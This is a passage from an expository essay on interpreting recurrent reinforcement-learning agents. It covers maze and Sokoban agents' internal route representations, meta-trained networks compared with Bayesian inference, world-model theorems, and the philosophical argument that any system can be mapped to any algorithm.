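Li and colleagues also found that similar routes correspond to similar cycles. They turned each route into an image that was brightest along the route and faded with distance from it, then compared these images with the average hidden state on each cycle. The two were correlated above 0.7 in each of ten independent directions. Artificial hidden states that produced the same actions as a trained agent matched the routes in only about three directions.

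This comparison shows that producing the right actions does not by itself create the match. But Li and colleagues generated each artificial state separately, so those states had no memory of earlier observations. A harder test would feed the same observations into an untrained recurrent network, whose hidden states would also depend somewhat on the route because different routes produce different observations.

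In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues changed the starting hidden state of GRU agents in the mazes. An agent that started with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. An agent that started with a hidden state from a settled cycle took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that matched the routes most closely and randomised everything else. When they randomised those directions and kept the rest, the agent took about 250 steps again. The part of the hidden state that corresponds to the route therefore controls where the agent goes.

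Several algorithms would still produce this result. The inserted state might contain a map of the maze, the direction of the goal or a series of turns, and any of these could take the agent quickly from its usual starting point to the goal. An experimenter could distinguish them by inserting the state and then blocking a corridor on the usual route. An agent that plans with a map should take the shortest detour the map allows, while an agent with only a series of turns should run into the obstacle and start searching again.

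The cycles also appear only after the agent has found a good route, so they do not describe the 250 steps in which it solves the maze. Li and colleagues say researchers still have to explain how rewards drive the hidden state from its starting point to a cycle. They suggest that analyzing the dynamics of this earlier period could reveal a learning algorithm inside the network, so they seem to see no conflict between describing the network by its dynamics and describing it as an algorithm.

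An older experiment shows how dynamical tools can help to identify a variable in an algorithm. Bechtel describes a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb, such as "feed", although the nearest noun was singular. Using the statistical method that Li and colleagues used to plot their loops, Elman found directions in the network's hidden state that differed between singular and plural subjects. This suggests that the network stores whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. An experimenter could test this by changing the stored value to singular and checking whether the network predicts "feeds". A comparable discovery about a maze agent would be finding a part of its hidden state that records whether a particular corridor is open, and that sends the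 agent another way when an experimenter changes it.

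## A trained agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban

Researchers have found records of this kind in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Parts of the agent's hidden state indicate which way each box will go, and changing those parts makes boxes go a different way. The engineers trained the agent with rewards and did not build a planner into it, but several researchers now say it plans. Some have also traced much of the process to individual weights, so we can compare an algorithmic description of the agent with a description of its parts.

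### The game and the network

The player moves up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square on the other side is free, and the player wins by getting every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Pushing a box onto a target earns a point, but it can also make the level unsolvable, for example if the target is at the mouth of a corridor and the box seals off another box inside.

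In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on levels with four boxes in a ten-by-ten grid whose outer squares are always wall. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every move. The training was model-free, so the agent had no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

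Their best all-round network has a hidden state with the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is the grid formed by one of these 32 numbers across the whole board. To update a square, the network combines the old values in the three-by-three block around it, using a small set of weights called a kernel. It uses the same kernel everywhere on the board, and information mostly travels one square at a time.

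The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. If i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s_t the hidden state and f one pass through the layers, then

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each pass is called a tick. This design gives the network a convenient place to keep a map and time to update it, but does not determine what the map contains.

### Behaviour that suggested planning

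Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead using a model of its environment. Guez and colleagues asked how such a definition should apply to a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. They instead defined planning by behaviour, proposing that a planning agent should cope with a huge variety of layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

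After a billion moves of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. An agent that used a learned model to imagine future moves solved 84 per cent, and a network built to mirror a planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. But a large network with no memory solved 96 per cent, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

The agent also generalised well. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. On levels with seven boxes, the larger agent's performance fell by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5 per cent.

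To test the effect of thinking time, researchers made the agent wait for up to ten moves at the start of a level. The image stayed the same, so the agent received no new information about the board, but its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. A lookup table that paired each image with a move could not have benefited either.

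However, a recurrent network could benefit from a delay even if it doesn't plan. Its hidden state starts empty and might need a few updates to settle into its usual range. The experiment shows that the extra updates help, but not that the network uses them to extend a plan.

### Reading a route from the hidden state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of an agent of the same design, which they had trained for 250 million moves. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the results.

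The researchers guessed that the agent would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the starting board alone doesn't show them.

To look for this information, Bush and colleagues used probes, simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Each probe had 160 weights and received only the 32 values that one layer stored at one square. The probes had to be limited because a flexible enough probe could compute a route itself, and with no restrictions at all, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board.

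The probes that read the hidden state were far more accurate than the baseline probes for both concepts, and about equally accurate in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input made little difference to these probes, but helped the baseline probes considerably. The network therefore stores its information about a square at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some routes grew forward from boxes and others grew backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route led a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, but a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In other levels, two boxes briefly had routes to the same target, until one route switched to a different target.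 Bush and colleagues regard these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They designed these levels for clarity, so the drawings don't establish how often such corrections happen.

A test with corridors provides stronger evidence. Each level had a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earned a point but blocked the corridor. Bush and colleagues used 80 levels for each length of corridor. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no extra thinking moves when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push. A network that only needed time to settle should need about the same delay for every length.

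### Steering the agent

A probe can read a value that has no effect on behaviour, so Bush and colleagues also altered the hidden state. Each direction in a probe has its own list of 32 weights, w. Adding w to the activations g at a square,

g′ = g + w

makes the hidden state there look more like one that predicts that direction.

They did this in levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random lists of similar size. They used 200 levels to test interventions on the agent's own path and 200 to test interventions on a box's route.

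| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random list | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random list | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random lists worked surprisingly often, so merely disturbing those squares probably accounts for some of the successes, but it can't account for most of those in the third layer. After the interventions, the probes also showed a new route continuing through squares that Bush and colleagues had not altered.

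Interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without thinking time. Adding a direction at the corridor's entrance, or one that sent the near box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This makes it harder to argue that the interventions only interfere with normal play.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions found at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 moves before they happened. When they altered its prediction for a single square, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success with any of them.

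The probe for the agent's own direction was less accurate than the box probe but still useful, scoring 72.3 against 86.4 on a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions. Yet altering its prediction changed the action as intended in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent with three attempts. Much of what this probe detects correlates with the agent's movement without controlling it, like the lamp on the ball-catching robot.

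Many failed interventions would have pushed a box against a wall when the rest of its route required moving it away from that wall. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the unaltered squares still contained the old route, which conflicted with the new instruction. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better route.

### Pacing and larger boards

Sometimes the agent walks in a loop without touching a box, even though this version of the game deducts 0.1 points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the loop gives the network more time to compute before a push that might be irreversible.

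If this is right, loops should begin when the plan is poor. Plans scored 51 at the start of a loop and 68 at comparable moments outside loops, on the measure used for the probes. They improved by 0.96 points per move during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. Most loops began in the first five moves of a level, and forcing the agent to do nothing for six moves removed about three-quarters of these early loops. When the experimenters replaced individual loops with equally long pauses, the agent took the same path for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels.

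They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still. These agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total time they spent standing still or walking in loops stayed about the same. So there is good evidence that most loops give the agent useful computing time, although some may be accidents. These loops differ from the limit cycles in the maze agents, which repeat a route that already works.

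The pauses help the agent avoid putting its first box on a target too early. Without them, it did so about four moves too early in the levels that it solved only with six moves of thinking time. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 moves of thinking time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried the network on larger boards. Its last stage accepts only a ten-by-ten grid, so they replaced it with a small readout of the next move. The readout agreed with the original stage on 77.9 per cent of moves in medium-difficulty levels. The modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels. The success rate is low, but a memorised list of positions could not have produced these solutions.

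### How one route forms

Probes show where the routes are, but not how the network builds them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the routes without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned movements. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

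Repeatedly erasing the stored values of these path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing just 37 of them, chosen at random, reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

In one of their examples, a box is above and to the left of its target, and two routes are equally good. Suppose the box is at a1 and the target at d4, with open floor around them. The table shows the route that goes down first. The other route goes right along row 1 and then down column d.

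| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box ↓ | | | |
| 2 | ↓ | | | |
| 3 | ↓ | | | |
| 4 | → | → | → | target |

The process starts with kernels that respond to the picture and raise the "down" and "right" values around the box. They also raise "right" at c4 and "down" at d3, the squares from which a push would put the box on the target. Pieces of both routes are visible within the first move.

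Other kernels then extend these pieces. If the box goes down from a1, it will be at a2, so a forward kernel uses the "down" value at a1 to raise "down" at a2. If the box is to go right from c4, it could have come from b4, so a backward kernel raises "right" at b4. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, which would be part of a model of the game.

Separate kernels handle turns. A push down from a3 brings the box to a4, where a turn kernel can raise "right". Turn kernels are weaker than straight ones, so the network tends to continue a route straight until something blocks it. Targets and walls contribute negative values that stop a route from running through them. When the piece from the box and the piece from the target meet at a4, they form a complete route.

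The box can't go both down and right from a1. Weights between the channels for different directions let each channel suppress the others at the same square. A simplified calculation shows how this turns a small difference into a choice. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.46, and that each channel's new value is 1.5 times its own old value minus 0.6 times the other's.

| Update | Down | Right |
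|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −0.07 |

The difference grows by a factor of 2.1 at each update, so "right" soon disappears. The real network is more complicated, but in the example from Taufeeque and colleagues it settled on "down" during the second move. The two routes were equally good, and "down" won because its channel reinforced itself slightly more strongly. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

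The agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Channels for the agent's movement copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and add a path from the agent to the box. Another group of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square, and a last group spreads that move across the board for the network's final stage. Altering the last group changed the agent's move to the intended one in 99.7 per cent of cases. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the route the agent has just used.

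### Crossings and dead ends

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, where competition between directions does not affect it. Once the first box has passed, the network moves the later push to a short-term channel.

Routes can also run into dead ends. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the extension kernels carried back along the route. This weakened the route enough for another one to replace it at the junction. When the experimenters made the values near the wall positive, the network kept a route that went through the wall.

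They tried the same intervention in 512 levels, at places where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels also take part in the competition between directions. This may explain the lower figure, but they did not repeat the test with those cases removed.

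The main analysis covers one network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the same pattern of mutual suppression.

### What the word "search" predicts

We can accurately describe all this as activation spreading through these kernels, and the network's 1.29 million parameters determine every move. Does it then help to know that the network searches in both directions?

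The search description helps experimenters choose an intervention. As with the ball-catching hand's landing point, thinking in terms of routes lets them work out which values to change to send a box around the other side of a wall. The description also applies to all five networks, although their weights differ and different channels may do the same job. The networks' patterns of weights count as similar because each one extends a route by one square, so looking only for similar patterns, as a critic might suggest, would still depend on the search description.

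The description also makes predictions about boards that the network never met in training. The results are mixed.

| If the network searches between boxes and targets | What happened |
|---|---|
| Routes should form even on a board with no agent | They formed, but on some boards they later disappeared |
| Routes should form for five or six boxes | They did |
| A new wall across a route should lead to a different route | It did in all five published examples |
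| Removing a wall should lead to a better route | It did in three of five published examples |
| More thinking time should solve longer zig-zag corridors | The agent solved boards up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16, whatever the thinking time |

Bush and colleagues report the tests with walls and with unusual numbers of boxes or agents, and the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues reports the zig-zags. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones. That would explain the missed shortcuts, but they did not test it.

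The kernels explain why the network fails on zig-zags. Values fade as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required them to last. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25, as well as a winding 40-by-40 level it had failed to solve before. With a factor of 1.4, the route in the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and other values changed erratically.

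Nobody would have predicted this repair from the word "search" alone, or from the weights without knowing that they extend routes. The most informative description of the agent is therefore a more specific one, that it extends routes from both ends, that the routes weaken with distance, and that the strongest route at the box suppresses the rest.

### Differences from textbook search

A standard search program such as A* keeps a list of the positions it has reached and the length of the path to each, and repeatedly picks one position to explore further. The Sokoban network instead extends many routes at once and stores directions at squares, whereas A* would store a separate board for each possible future.

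The network also doesn't compare the lengths of routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the hidden state with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route because it arrived with higher activation. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. A* would add up the lengths and choose the shorter route both times. In ordinary play, the network usually finds short routes because they take fewer updates to complete.

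This result rules out A* but not every kind of search. A simpler program could extend all its routes at the same rate and stop when the first one connects. It too would normally find the shortest route without comparing lengths, and an experimenter could make it choose the longer route by giving that route a head start.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They counted it as searching only if it generated several plans, evaluated their outcomes and chose the best. They could not find a value for each plan with a probe, and they found no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A* examined. Since the network does not work like A*, the missing correlation is weak evidence against other kinds of search.

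In their 2025 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent represents competing routes at the same time and has a way of choosing between them. They treat a route's activation as something like an estimate of its value. Targets raise the activation and obstacles lower it, but the route's length does not directly affect it, even though training penalised every move. On this basis, they call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own optimisation.

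The experiments support the claim that the strongest route wins. They give less support to the claim that a route's strength measures how good it is, since the network can choose the longer of two routes and can break a tie because of a quirk in its weights. Whether the process still counts as search depends partly on how search is defined. Someone who knows how the routes compete can predict the same moves whether or not the process is called search.

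### Unexplained behaviour and other networks

Some of the agent's play remains unexplained. It may push one box part of the way, move another, and then return to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't yet know how or when the network switches between boxes. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. The researchers could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

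Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a network without memory that plays Sokoban, and in an agent with the original design that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They cite work by Erik Jenner and colleagues, who found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not investigate planning more broadly. No one has analyzed these networks in as much detail as the original Sokoban agent, so they may form their plans differently.

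Sokoban may also be unusually suited to search in both directions, because the network can work forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Many environments lack such obvious places to begin either search. The hidden state also has a separate place for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a network with a different design, such as a transformer, might learn another algorithm even for the same game.

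## Agents trained to learn, compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm

Researchers had to work out the Sokoban agent's algorithm by studying the trained network. For some simpler tasks, statisticians already know the best possible algorithm, so researchers can train a network on one of these tasks and check whether its internal states correspond to the algorithm's variables.

### Learning with fixed weights

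In meta-training, engineers train a recurrent network on many related tasks. Each episode begins with a new task, such as predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias the network isn't told. The engineers adjust the weights until the network does well on average across episodes, and then stop changing them. The trained network still improves during each new episode, because its hidden state changes with what it observes.

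This improvement is part of the network's policy, not its training, so two kinds of learning are involved. Engineers wrote the slow procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody wrote the fast one that adjusts the hidden state to a particular coin. The question is whether the fast procedure is Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities from evidence.

### Ten tosses of a coin

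Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. Bayesian inference then needs only two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. Each head adds 1 to α, each tail adds 1 to β, and the predicted chance of heads is

α/(α + β)

After 7 heads and 3 tails, α is 8 and β is 4, so the prediction is 8/12, or about 0.67, slightly lower than the observed frequency of 0.7. The difference is larger after a single toss that lands heads, when the observed frequency is 1 but the Bayesian prediction is 2/3.

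Training should push a network towards these predictions. The network's penalty after each toss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual result. Among episodes that begin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, the next toss lands heads about two-thirds of the time, so predicting two-thirds gives the lowest average penalty.

The order of the tosses doesn't matter. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give α = 3 and β = 2, so an algorithm that stores only the counts is in the same state after either sequence. After ten tosses it can be in any of 11 states, although there are 1,024 possible sequences.

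A network could predict equally well by storing the whole sequence and counting the heads each time. It would predict 8/12 after any of the 120 sequences with 7 heads in 10 tosses, but its internal state would be different for each one. An intervention could distinguish it from the counting algorithm even though its predictions could not, because the two methods store different things. Adding one to the stored number of heads makes the counting algorithm predict 9/13, or 0.69. Changing a stored toss from tails to heads makes the other network predict 9/12, or 0.75, because this also removes a tail.

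### Whether one machine can simulate the other

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, developed a way to look for this difference in trained networks. They used 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, which might be a coin toss, one of three symbols or a number drawn from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out at unknown rates. It has to balance trying the less familiar lever against pulling the one that has paid better so far. If each pull either pays or doesn't, the optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each lever has succeeded and failed.

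Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task, using episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and on the bandit tasks they earned almost the same reward as an optimal agent. In the plotted examples, the networks also performed well for 30 steps, which a memorised table of 20-step episodes could not have done.

To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Let g be the function that gives a machine's next state, and f the function that gives its output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a translation φ from N's states to M's states such that, for every state s that N can reach and every input x,

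φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

The first equation means that updating N and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating M. The second means that the outputs agree. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

The counting algorithm can simulate the network that stores whole sequences, because φ only has to count the heads and tails in each sequence. The reverse is impossible because the state α = 8, β = 4 would have to map to 120 different network states, and a function can map it to only one.

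A real network's state is a long list of numbers, 64 in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, so an exact match is unlikely. Mikulik and colleagues first reduced the list to the directions in which the states varied most, keeping as many as the optimal algorithm has variables. They then used 500 episodes to train a small network to act as φ and another 500 to test it. They measured how far each translated state was from the correct one, and how much the output changed when they replaced a state with its translation.

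The optimal algorithm simulated the trained networks very well. The networks simulated the algorithm less well, and often produced noticeably wrong outputs when given translated states. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks had not fully learned to ignore the order of the observations. Training does not penalise a network for storing more than it needs.

The method could also have caused some of these errors. When Mikulik and colleagues put a translated state into a network, they set all the directions they had not used to their average values. The directions they used accounted for between 88 and 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' states, so the variation they left out may have mattered.

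Even some untrained networks had states that translated well into the optimal algorithm's. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every sequence, so a flexible enough translation can compute the counts itself. A good match between states in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to count. The evidence is stronger for the trained networks because they also produced the right outputs. But the paper's title is stronger than its results support, because its test of equivalence was two-way simulation, which the trained networks only partly passed.

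### The same comparison on harder tasks

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. One was the original bandit, and in another the levers' reward rates changed over time. In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 points and another hides a tiger that takes away 100. The agent can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for the tiger. Listening is unreliable. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the tiger is on the left is 80 per cent after the agent hears it there once and about 94 per cent after two such results. The optimal agent keeps track of this probability, which is called its belief state.

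Kuo and colleagues trained one kind of agent with rewards alone. They trained a second kind to predict its next observation and reward as well. Its policy could use only a small layer of the network that carried these predictions. The first kind had a layer of the same size.

The results confirm the main findings of Mikulik and colleagues. In most tasks, the agents trained with rewards alone earned nearly as much as an optimal agent, but the belief states did not translate well into the states of their recurrent layers. The belief states also translated poorly into the recurrent layers of the agents trained to predict. The small layer in those agents came closest to matching the belief states in both directions.

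Meta-training with rewards does not always produce optimal behaviour. One bandit had a target lever worth 5 points, nine others worth 1 point, and an "oracle" lever whose small payout identified the target. For example, a payout of 0.3 meant the third lever was the target. Agents trained with rewards alone learned to pull the oracle lever first but did not use its information consistently. The agents trained to predict learned the optimal policy.

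The agents with the better internal match also performed better in a new situation. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a version of the Tiger task in which the tiger moved and listening was right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them with listening that was right 80 per cent of the time. The agents trained to predict lost about 16 points per episode on average, and the others lost about 26. This suggests that a compact belief state is useful but doesn't prove it, because training on predictions might help with new situations in other ways.

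Engineers can also design a network to ignore the order of its observations, which these networks fail to learn to do. Li and Yang (2026) meta-train a network of this kind in *Learning to Infer*. Such a network would treat heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads alike even before training, so treating them alike afterward would not be evidence of what it had learned.

### What success guarantees about the inside

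Several theorems seem to prove that an agent that performs well has a model of its world, which might let us skip these comparisons. But "model" means different things in different theorems.

The oldest comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as Watt's governor does with an engine's speed. Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning their structures match.

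Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the good regulator theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. The "model" is this function, which can assign the same action to every state. Suppose that a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather if its vent is closed. The best simple regulator keeps the vent closed, and under the theorem, that counts as a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that this is not what people normally mean by making a model.

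Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a decision that doesn't affect its surroundings, such as a diagnosis or a bet. The agent must decide well after any of a very large set of changes to those surroundings, and it is told what has changed. The best decision must also depend on how the surroundings behave. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, one can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success. This model consists of a diagram of which variables cause which others and the probabilities involved.

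For example, suppose that turning on a switch lights a bulb with an unknown probability p. We tell the agent that someone will turn on the switch with probability q and will otherwise unscrew the bulb, so the chance of light is qp. If a win pays the same either way, a good agent bets on light only when qp is more than 0.5. If the agent starts betting on light when q passes 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is only approximate and may leave out weak causes.

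The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment must have a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its probabilities must stay fixed. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n smaller goals in sequence, and sometimes a choice between two such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

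√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n is 101 and at most 0.006 when n is 10,001.

The method again relies on choices. Suppose a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.8, and a robot has to choose between two goals, making the door open more than k times in 100 pushes or making it open k times or fewer. A competent robot will choose the first goal for every k up to 79 and the second from 80 onwards, so its choices reveal that the probability is about 0.8.

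The theorem does not apply to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in one step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy contains no information about these probabilities. But their method can still work when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. They tested it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

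| Theorem | What the agent has to do | What "model" means |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Regulate an outcome as successfully and simply as possible | A rule that gives an action for each state of the system |
| Richens and Everitt | Decide well after a wide range of known changes | A causal diagram and its probabilities, recoverable from the agent's decisions |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve long sequences of goals in a fully visible environment | The probabilities of moving between states, recoverable from the agent's policy |

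Neither of the newer theorems covers the coin-predicting network, which cannot observe the coin's bias and receives no signal when the coins change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the 2025 result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

Even where a theorem applies, it doesn't establish how the agent works. Geiger and colleagues discuss Conant and Ashby's theorem and the 2024 theorem, and object that such results don't restrict the mapping between the agent and the model. The results also don't show what form the model's states take inside the agent. Geiger and colleagues compare them to the proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm. They still consider the results useful, because knowing that an agent succeeds can narrow down what kind of agent it might be.

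The objection also applies to the 2025 theorem, although less strongly. Its method is the same for every agent and uses only the agent's choices, so the information about the door must come from the robot and not from a translation fitted to that robot. But a lookup table with the best action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could recover the figure of 0.8 from the table's choices even though no entry contained that number. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

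In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) criticises Conant and Ashby's theorem and a related principle for defining "internal model" so loosely that it covers systems that don't use one. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having a model. Searle could accept that theorem, because he thinks computation always depends on an observer's interpretation.

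### "Implements Bayesian inference" and "predicts optimally"

Someone who says that the coin network implements Bayesian inference may mean only that it makes the best predictions, which are by definition those that Bayesian inference gives from the correct prior. In this sense, "Bayesian" is a relabelling, as "inference" was for the engine controller with fixed constants.

The Bayesian description is more informative if it specifies the prior. Mikulik and colleagues trained some networks on coins that mostly land tails, for which α starts at 1 and β at 5. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the best prediction for these coins is 8/16. A network trained with the uniform prior should still predict 8/12 if given one of these coins. We could not predict this mistake if we knew only that the network predicted optimally in training. We could predict it from the formula (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), even though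 the formula does not describe how the network calculates its answer.

The description adds something to this formula if it means that the network's algorithm is to keep a running summary equivalent to the two counts, update it after each toss and base its predictions on it. The results of Mikulik and colleagues support much of this claim, because the researchers could translate the networks' states into the counts and recover the right predictions. The networks probably store other information too, but that wouldn't make the claim false, just as a person who writes down every toss can still make her predictions from a separate tally.

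It remains uncertain whether the networks make their predictions from such a tally. An experimenter could test this by running a network on 7 heads and 3 tails, then replacing only the part of its hidden state that seems to hold the counts with the same part from a run with 8 heads and 3 tails. If the network relies on that part, it should predict a probability of 9/13 for heads, then 10/14 if the next toss is heads. If it relies on a record of the whole sequence stored elsewhere, it should still predict 8/12, then 9/13 if the next toss is heads.

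## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

To swap the counts inside the coin network, an experimenter must first decide which part of its hidden state holds them. This decision maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and the result of the experiment depends on which mappings she allows. Philosophers noticed in the 1980s that if the choice of mapping is free enough, a rock counts as running a program. In 2025 computer scientists proved a similar result for neural networks, using a much stricter definition of running a program.

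### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. On his view, a rock warming in the morning sun implements an automaton that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B.

| Moment | Temperature of the rock | State of the automaton |
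|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0° | A |
| 2 | 10.1° | B |
| 3 | 10.2° | A |
| 4 | 10.3° | B |

We can define A as "10.0 or 10.2 degrees" and B as "10.1 or 10.3 degrees". For these four moments the rock goes from A to B and back again, just as the automaton does. Each temperature, together with the sunshine, also causes the next one. The construction requires only that the rock is never in exactly the same state twice, which Putnam thought was true of any object that outside influences can reach. The same four temperatures would match an automaton that counts from one to four. Richmond's rock, which "added" 5 and 7, works by the same method.

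In 1992, Searle claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind his back has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the textbook definition of computation, he argued, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall would run any program.

Geiger and colleagues point out that both arguments assume that a machine has a single undivided state at each moment and that the mapping has to meet very few conditions. David Chalmers attacked both assumptions in 1996.

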